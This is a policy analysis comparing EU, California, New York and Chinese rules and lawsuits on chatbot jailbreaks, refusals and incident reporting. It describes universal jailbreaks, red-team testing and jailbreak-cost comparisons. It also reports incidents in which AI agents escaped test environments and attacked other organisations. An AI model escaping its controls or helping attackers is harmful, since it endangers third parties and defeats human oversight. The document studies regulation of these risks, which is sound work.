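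After release, the developer monitors how people use the model and gives some independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It promises not to take legal action against them if they follow certain rules, and it usually cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms are more generous than the secrecy agreements under which some researchers report jailbreaks to American companies, but they protect only evaluators chosen under criteria the developer sets.

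### A jailbreak two months later

Suppose a company that has signed the chapter releases a model on 1 March 2027. Tests showed that without safeguards the model could help a novice make a chemical weapon, but the company releases it because the safeguards withstood attacks by its own red team and an outside one. On 3 May someone posts a universal jailbreak that makes the model answer almost any question about toxic chemicals.

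The company should notice quickly, since the chapter's examples of monitoring include watching public forums and paying outsiders who report flaws. It then has good reason to believe its case for release no longer holds, which triggers a new risk assessment. It also has to check whether its whole safety framework is still adequate, because one of its safeguards has become much less effective.

| What happens | What the company must do | Deadline |
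|---|---|---|
| The case for release no longer seems to hold | Repeat the full risk assessment and update the Model Report | A "reasonable" time, then five business days to give the AI Office the approved update |
| The company finds the risk unacceptable | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, strengthen the safeguards and reassess | Before it goes on offering the model |
| Another of its models had skipped tests by comparison with this one, which no longer counts as safe | Find another model to compare it with, or do the tests it skipped | Six months |
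| The model's answers contribute to serious harm to someone's health | Send the AI Office a first report | 15 days after learning of the model's involvement |
| The model's answers contribute to a death | Send the AI Office a first report | 10 days after learning of the model's involvement |

The company would have to send an update at least every four weeks until it resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days afterward.

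The table has a gap near the top because no fixed reporting deadline applies on 3 May. Nobody has been hurt, so no serious incident has occurred. If someone had tried to use the answers and failed, this would count as a near miss under the chapter. A near miss can be a reason to update the Model Report, but it has no deadline of its own. The company could therefore spend weeks on its reassessment before formally telling the AI Office about a jailbreak that anyone can read about online.

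If the company decides that the risk is still acceptable, it can keep the model on sale while it works on a fix. It might argue, perhaps correctly, that the jailbreak produces answers too inaccurate to use, or that its account monitoring would catch anyone trying it. The company would be the first to judge whether those arguments are sound.

### What the AI Office could order

The AI Office could act before it receives the updated report. Under *Article 91* of the Act (European Commission online edition), the Commission can demand the company's test records and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states. The Office can bring in independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. Its experts could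 then try the jailbreak, check the answers and test whether the company's fix works.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission could require the company to add safeguards if the evaluation raised a serious and well-supported concern. It could also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article requires an earlier evaluation only for the demand for safeguards, so in an emergency the Commission could probably restrict a model without one. It could also accept the company's offer to fix the problem and make it legally binding.

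The article lets the Commission order a company to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and representation in the EU, but oddly does not mention Article 55. To force a change in safeguards, the Commission would have to use its other powers or threaten a fine.

Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission must show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, give it a chance to respond and take into account what it promised under the Code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

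The jailbreak would not by itself prove negligence, since testers have found one in almost every system they have studied closely. A company would be in much more trouble if its red team had worked for only two days, or if the company had known about the jailbreak since March and done nothing. The European procedure gives a developer a clearer idea of what it might have to defend than the letter that shut down Claude Fable 5 did, but it could take longer to protect the public.

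### Enforcement since August 2026

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says technical talks with developers are its first choice, but that it may use formal powers when talks are not enough. It used those powers within a month of gaining them.

The first formal requests for information probably went out on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents model developers in their dealings with the AI Office. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which cannot be right because the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had already confirmed the requests in an interview published on 26 August.

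The Commission sent two sets of requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that one set asked leading developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and said that some developers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The other set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine.

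Attention soon moved to incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, and on 6 November it sent them further questions.

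Virkkunen explained the reason in Lisbon three days later, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. This suggests the Commission might not learn of the imagined jailbreak, which would have no fixed reporting deadline unless it caused serious harm.

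The November questions also covered how the two companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

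A formal case could settle how far the Act applies inside a developer's own laboratory. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Act exempts some research and that lawyers dispute whether the exemption covers these incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A jailbreak of a public chatbot does not raise the question of a research exemption, because the model is already on the market.

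Dangerous answers have had less attention. In October, Virkkunen said the risks were mostly in cybersecurity for now, but warned that people might one day use very capable models to develop biological weapons, or that such models might fall into terrorists' hands, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She also said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Code is less strict, since it allows a dangerous model on the market if safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

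### Who has signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) also lists Microsoft. When the Code came out in summer 2025, Meta announced that it would not sign. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed the Safety and Security chapter but not the two on transparency and copyright.

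The AI Office said that until August 2026 it would treat signatories to the Code that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That grace period is over, but signatories can still point to the Code when the Commission asks how they comply. Meta, which did not sign, has to defend its own methods.

### Is the Code too loose?

The duties in Article 55 are binding, so the complaint that the Code is voluntary matters less than it seems. But a company that signs the Code and then breaks one of its commitments has not necessarily broken the law. The Commission can fine the company only for infringing the Act or failing to cooperate with an investigation, so the Commission might have to argue in court that Article 55 requires "sufficiently robust" safeguards.

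The glossary defines "state of the art", a phrase the chapter uses throughout, as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", despite complaints that the phrase is undefined. This definition would not help a tester much, and best practice in turn means whatever developers themselves accept as best. The AI Office can still apply the definition by comparing developers. For example, FAR.AI estimated that Grok 4.5 was far cheaper to jailbreak than Claude Fable 5. A developer whose model was among the cheapest to jailbreak would find it hard to claim that its safeguards were at the forefront.

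The most serious complaint is that developers set their own risk tolerance. The Code limits this freedom more than the companies' own policies do. A signatory promises to go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies make exceptions for when competitors are less careful, but the chapter does not. A company could try to include its rivals' models in its definition of acceptable risk, but it would have to justify this to the AI Office. The requirement for measurable tiers is also awkward for Anthropic, which says it cannot yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed its threshold for new biological weapons.

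The AI Office still depends on what companies tell it. In November several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. According to Uuk, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting had already called in July 2025 for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. The public sees even less than the AI Office, because developers publish only summaries of their reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk.

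The usual objection to stricter standards is that any fixed number would soon be out of date, and the Act's own threshold is good evidence for this. The drafters of the chapter assumed that a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would cover only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass it within a few years. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, called the figure outdated in April and expected tens of models to exceed it in the coming months. The Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary, but in May 2026 it was still reviewing it.

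Safeguards change even faster. Suppose the EU had required every model to withstand an expert jailbreaker for one hour, at a time when the AI Security Institute could still break a leading model in minutes. Within six months, that requirement would have been far below what the best developers could achieve. A new automated attack could just as quickly make it impossible to meet.

This is a good reason to keep such numbers out of legislation, which is slow to change, but not to do without them. The drafters suggested reviewing the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and continuing guidance from the AI Office in between. The AI Office could state in that guidance how long a skilled tester should currently need to break a leading model's chemistry safeguards, and revise the figure each year. A developer whose model fell short could still try to justify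 releasing it, but would have to explain why its safeguards were weaker than its competitors'.

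## California and New York: disclosure duties and what courts may add

California and New York have laws that mainly require developers of the largest models to publish safety rules and follow them. Neither law requires a chatbot to refuse anything. If a chatbot gives someone detailed help with a chemical weapon and nobody gets hurt, the developer has not necessarily broken either law and does not have to report it. Both legislatures earlier passed stricter bills that might have required a report. Victims of two shootings are now suing OpenAI under older law, but courts can award them damages only because the harm has already happened.

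### California's two bills

The California legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill, archived in AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such a model from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and required an outside auditor to check their compliance every year.

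Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Guide to SB 1047* that it doesn't require anyone to prevent every harm. SB 1047 listed what a court should consider: how good the developer's safety plan was, whether the developer followed it, how the plan compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had assessed the risks.

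Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It also applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework describing their capability thresholds, safeguards and use of outside testers, and comply with it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text.

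SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. It does not ban the release of a dangerous model. The law does not cover models trained with less computing power than the threshold, regardless of the answers they give. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

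### New York's two versions

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally similar to SB 1047. The version the legislature first passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have required appropriate safeguards and banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests.

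Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had already agreed with the legislature on changes that brought the act into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the changes on 27 March 2026. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

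| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, first version | RAISE Act, amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Replaced in 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care; release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Use appropriate safeguards; release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
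| Scale of harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from certain attacks | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk to life | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk to life |
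| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047's penalties would have risen with the cost of the computing power used to train a model. If that cost was $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat would have been $100 million. Under SB 53 the maximum is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to owe it. The EU can fine a developer 3% of its turnover. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and New York's act expressly gives private citizens no right to sue under it.

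New York went further than California in one respect, because its act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that developers must register with and help fund. The office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements.

### A dangerous answer that hurts nobody

Suppose that in January 2027 a jailbroken chatbot gives a user accurate, detailed help with making a chemical weapon. The developer notices a week later and closes the account, and the user never builds anything.

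The developer would not have to report this in either state. Both laws define four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require death, injury or other actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model that deceives its own developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The 24-hour deadline applies only after one of these incidents has occurred. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments to SB 53 limited some of the categories to incidents that had actually caused harm.

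Whether the developer had broken the law would depend largely on its own promises. If it had committed in its framework to checking every conversation with a classifier, and the classifier was switched off, it would have failed to comply. If it had committed only to taking appropriate measures, the same answer would probably not be a breach. A company could also be liable if it had told the public that its safeguards reliably blocked such requests while its own tests showed otherwise.

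Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on its contractors' platforms until April 2026, more than three months after SB 53 took effect. That could be a breach only if the company's framework promised classifiers there and the law covers that use of models. Neither is obvious, because under SB 53, giving outsiders access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it is not deployment.

The user would know about the answer, and so would the developer if its monitoring worked, but the state probably would not. In California, employees responsible for assessing these risks may go to the attorney general if they reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, and the company may not punish them for it. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents, but the answer would not count as one. Reports that reach the state are exempt from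 public-records requests, and California will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act might each have required the developer to report such an event within 72 hours. Both counted the "critical failure" of technical or administrative controls as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A single harmful answer might not have met that test, but a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons probably would have.

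The argument for the narrower definition is that safeguards fail often, so a duty to report every failure could overwhelm officials with reports and discourage companies from looking for jailbreaks. But a rule could cover only the far fewer failures that expose a capability above the developer's own threshold. New York's new office could probably add such a requirement without new legislation.

### The suits against OpenAI

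People injured by an attacker can sue a developer without relying on an AI-specific law, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act takes away claims under other laws. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over harm to consumers by September 2026. The most important suits about help to violent attackers arose from two shootings. Neither involved a chemical or biological weapon, but the same legal questions would come up if one had.

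In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. The accused man's ChatGPT records include questions from the hours before the attack about when the student union was busiest and how the country would react to a shooting there, according to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*. OpenAI says it identified the account after the attack and gave the information to the police. Survivors and relatives have sued OpenAI in federal court. One survivor also sued more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to Sutton (2026) in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. In October OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three of the suits. The plaintiffs then amended their claims, and OpenAI asked again for dismissal, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 25 November in *OpenAI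 Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened his own investigation in April 2026. By 21 April it had become a criminal investigation, according to KIOS's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 1 June, as WFSU's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026) reports, and in late September he asked the judge to halt the company's development of new models until it added safety measures. He has also proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes (Espy, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, 2026).

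Florida had no AI law to rely on when its attorney general began investigating OpenAI. Tim Kaye, a law professor at Stetson University, said the state could use public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that endangers the community (Arradondo, *Florida attorney general investigates OpenAI, claims ChatGPT assisted FSU mass shooter*). He said a state can use it to prevent future harm. That makes it one of the few existing tools that might be used against a dangerous answer before anyone acts on it.

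The other shooting killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the previous June for violating its usage policy but had not told the police, and the attacker opened a second account. Victims' families are suing in federal court in California, and 30 more suits were filed in September. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports that the judge has ordered the release of the attacker's chat logs on 8 December, with weapon-making instructions removed. SB 53 would not have made those conversations public, so the suits have already led to more disclosure than the law has.

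Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT gave a woman in North Carolina a personalised plan to murder her husband.

### What a victim has to prove

To win a negligence case, a victim generally has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* notes. The imagined chemical-weapon answer would give nobody a claim for damages, because nobody was injured. Negligence law could still influence the developer beforehand, because it may fear having to pay damages if a later user builds a weapon and injures someone.

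A court is less likely to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime if the company could not have foreseen it. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the Florida gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Much depends on whether a court thinks the company had to foresee the particular attack or only that some users would attempt violence. Developers cannot predict which user will attack, but all the leading ones test for violent misuse because they expect some users to try it.

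The families in the Tumbler Ridge cases have a stronger argument because OpenAI had already banned that particular user. California courts have long required psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, reports that OpenAI told the court in November that this standard should not apply to it. A therapist has a few dozen patients and knows them personally, whereas OpenAI has more than a billion users and mostly relies on software to spot dangerous ones. OpenAI's position is much closer to a therapist's once its employees have reviewed and closed an account.

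**Reasonable practice.** Courts ask what a careful company would have done. Under a well-known formula that the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, a defendant who omits a precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a classifier costs a developer $20 million a year, including business lost through over-refusal, and lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by 1 in 200. Leaving it out would be careless, because it prevents an expected loss of $50 million a year. If it lowered the chance by only 1 in 2,000, that figure would fall to $5 million, and leaving it out would be reasonable. Nobody knows the real probabilities well, so the lawyers would mostly argue about uplift.

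When courts decide whether a company was negligent, they consider what other companies do, but common practice is not conclusive. In a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, Judge Learned Hand held the tug owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tug companies supplied them. A developer therefore could not defend its model's weak refusals just by showing that its rivals' models refused no better.

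**Causation.** The victim must usually show that the injury would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. OpenAI argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If the attacker could easily have found the same facts with a search engine, the chatbot's answer probably made no difference. SB 53 similarly excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form. But GAO's investigators found that a chatbot can gather scattered facts into a workable plan, which may not be publicly available in that form.

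Uplift trials could help show whether a model caused a harm. Suppose 100 people in a large group would succeed at a task without a model, and 142 would succeed with it. The model accounts for 42 of the 142 successes, or about 30%. In general the share is 1 − 1/*U*, where *U* is the uplift ratio, so it passes 50% only when the model more than doubles people's chances of success. Some American courts have reasoned this way about exposure to toxic substances, because a plaintiff in a civil case must show that the exposure more likely than not caused the harm.

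The 1.42 in this example is the pooled estimate from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, and it would not be enough. Zhang and colleagues found a gain of about three and a half times on written biology problems, which would give 71%. But both figures are averages for novices at particular tasks, and a court would learn more from the attacker's own chat logs. The logs may also show that the model encouraged the attacker, which a search engine cannot do in the same way.

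OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is not a product, which matters because a victim of a defective product may not have to prove carelessness. The two sides disagree about whether the First Amendment protects the company's conduct, and Capriel (2026), in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, reports one plaintiff's argument that it does not. Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for much of what their users post, looks like a weaker defence because the company's own system writes the chatbot's answers.

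### Failed tests and company policies as evidence

Published tests are most useful for showing that a company knew its refusals could fail. For example, none of the four companies covered by GAO's published audit can now claim to be unaware of the problem. The tests can also show that better protection was possible. FAR.AI's finding that Grok 4.5 was far cheaper to jailbreak than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would help a victim suing Grok's maker, but it would help OpenAI if OpenAI were sued.

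A developer would reply that the tests involved other versions of its model and more skilled users. That objection is reasonable when the attacker simply asked and got an answer, because the attacker used no jailbreak. Better evidence would be the share of dangerous questions that the model answers for ordinary users, which usually only the company knows. In a lawsuit, the victim can demand the company's internal test results and messages.

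Company policies can also help a victim's lawsuit. A safety framework shows which dangers the company expected and what it considered an adequate response. If the company ignored its own rules, a jury may well see that as careless, though breaking an internal rule does not automatically prove negligence. Changes made after an attack are less useful to the victim. OpenAI has improved its police referrals and its detection of repeat offenders since Tumbler Ridge, but American federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use later improvements to prove earlier negligence, because that could discourage companies from making them.

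Using a company's promises against it may lead it to promise less. SB 53 has the same weakness, since a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one. SB 1047 partly avoided this by directing courts to consider the quality of a developer's plan as well as whether the developer had followed it.

### Can Washington override the states?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

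In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides state AI laws where they conflict with it. The privacy group EPIC says the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). No court has tested the theory. The Justice Department and xAI had sued Colorado over its 2024 AI law, but the state replaced it with a weaker one in May before any judge had ruled, so federal pressure can weaken state laws without a court victory.

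Congress could override the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year override in a June draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would let stricter state laws stand. Obernolte has not yet agreed to it, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but the Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

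Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That would give the government an explicit legal basis for an order like the one that shut down Claude Fable 5. Senator Maria Cantwell's separate framework would require developers to promptly report failures of critical safeguards. Of the federal proposals, hers comes closest to covering a dangerous answer that causes no harm.

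### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a broader federal law in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Outside testing and independent evaluators would do the most to address unreliable refusals, because someone other than the developer would see the results.

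David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He was accusing leading companies of seeking rules that protect them from competitors. The worry is reasonable, because compliance costs take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A $20 million testing bill would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but 20% for one with $100 million. Officials with the power to block training might also be more lenient with companies they know well.

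A revenue threshold like the $500 million in SB 53 and the RAISE Act would solve much of the cost problem by exempting small developers. The waiting period would also apply first to the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The threshold would not reduce favouritism.

Conflicting state laws also burden small firms. At a December panel reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, gave this as one reason for a single national approach. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to overriding the states for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

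## China's minimum refusal rate

China sets numerical targets for refusals, unlike California, New York and the European Union. Under its standards for public chatbots, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and at most 5% of a set of permitted ones. Developers normally run this test themselves and submit the results before launch. The forbidden questions mostly concern politics and discrimination, so a model can pass without being asked about weapons or computer intrusion.

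### Filing before launch

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to the public. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep their services free of banned content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, advocacy of terrorism and ethnic hatred. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. Regulators can suspend the service of a provider that refuses to correct a violation.

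Filing works much like licensing. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the process based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. A company submits its own safety assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also creates accounts so that provincial offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can test the model before launch. If officials are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. One lawyer said that companies can't really fail, though some may repeat this cycle for a long time. The officials do not publish what they test.

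By August 2024 the regulator had accepted 190 filings. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, including 133 added in September and October, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that run on already filed models had completed a simpler registration.

Officials see less of what happens after launch. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, studied more than 6,000 registry records and found that they generally don't show new versions of a model. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share one entry. The standards call for developers to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, but don't define "important". Review of a newly developed model takes two to five months, so filing every version would be slow.

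The 2023 measures also require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. If officials counted instructions for a chemical weapon as illegal content, the provider would have to report the answer even if nobody was hurt. Neither California nor New York requires this. Providers must also report people who use their services for illegal activities. Since much political speech is illegal in China, this duty could expose a dissident as easily as someone planning a bombing.

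### The 95% and 5% test

The commonly cited figures are correct. They first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document known as TC260-003, from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The figures are the same in its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The text of that standard is in the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

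| | Questions the model should refuse | Questions the model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size of the question bank | 500 | 500 |
| Topics | 17 risks, in two groups: violations of "socialist core values" and discrimination | China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, history and similar subjects, plus gender, age, occupation and health |
| Minimum per topic | 20 | 20 |
| Random sample for the test | At least 300 | At least 300 |
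| Pass mark | Refuses at least 95% | Refuses at most 5% |

Developers should update both banks at least once a month. A separate test uses at least 1,000 questions from a third bank and covers all 31 risks that the standard lists, including commercial violations and harm to other people's rights. At least 90% of the answers must be free of those risks.

A provider may run the tests itself or hire an outside agency. According to industry insiders cited by Bit Wise in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, almost no provider hires one. Under TC260-003, a provider that assesses itself must have three people sign the report: its legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the head of the assessment's legal part. Signing gives them a reason to care about the result, but all three work for the company that wants to launch.

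The 95% and 5% figures have limited legal force. TC260-003 listed them among its requirements, but the 2025 standard, which ranks higher, is only "recommended" and puts them in an appendix marked "for reference". Its main text requires a model only to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others. Companies still have good reason to meet the figures, because officials can withhold approval. Bit Wise calls compliance necessary but not sufficient.

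Provincial offices often demand better scores than the standard requires, according to NetEase, a Chinese technology company that helps developers comply. NetEase advises developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report from July 2024 that companies had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions their model would decline, at least ten times the published minimum.

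A margin above the minimum also makes a company less likely to fail by chance. A model that refuses exactly 95% of a large question bank will, on average, fail to refuse 15 questions in a random sample of 300. That is the most the standard allows, so the model would pass only slightly more than half the time. A model that refuses 97% would pass about 98% of the time.

### Are weapons and hacking on the list?

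Eight of the 17 risks behind the forbidden questions concern "socialist core values": subverting state power, endangering national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, false and harmful information, and anything else that the law prohibits. The other nine are forms of discrimination. The list does not mention weapons or hacking. According to the *Journal*, about half of the questions that companies submitted concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

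A developer could put a question about explosives under terrorism or under the catch-all for prohibited content. The minimum of 20 questions for each risk accounts for only 340 of the 500, so the developer could include more. But the standard doesn't require any questions about making a weapon.

Including some weapons questions would not guarantee that the model refused them, because the standard sets one overall refusal rate. GovAI warns that this kind of average can hide a gap. A model that answered all 20 weapons questions in a bank of 500 but refused the other 480 would score 96% and usually pass. A separate pass mark for each topic would prevent this.

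TC260-003 mentioned these dangers once, in a sentence telling providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for them. The 2025 standard omits this sentence.

TC260 has since addressed the subject in a separate series, the AI Safety Governance Frameworks. Version 2.0, from September 2025, covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and introduces a risk-grading scheme, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). China Daily quotes the framework's warning that extremists or terrorists could use AI to learn how to design and make such weapons.

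TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, with guidance from the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and the document adds a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. These frameworks classify risks and recommend countermeasures, but do not change the standard's list of forbidden topics.

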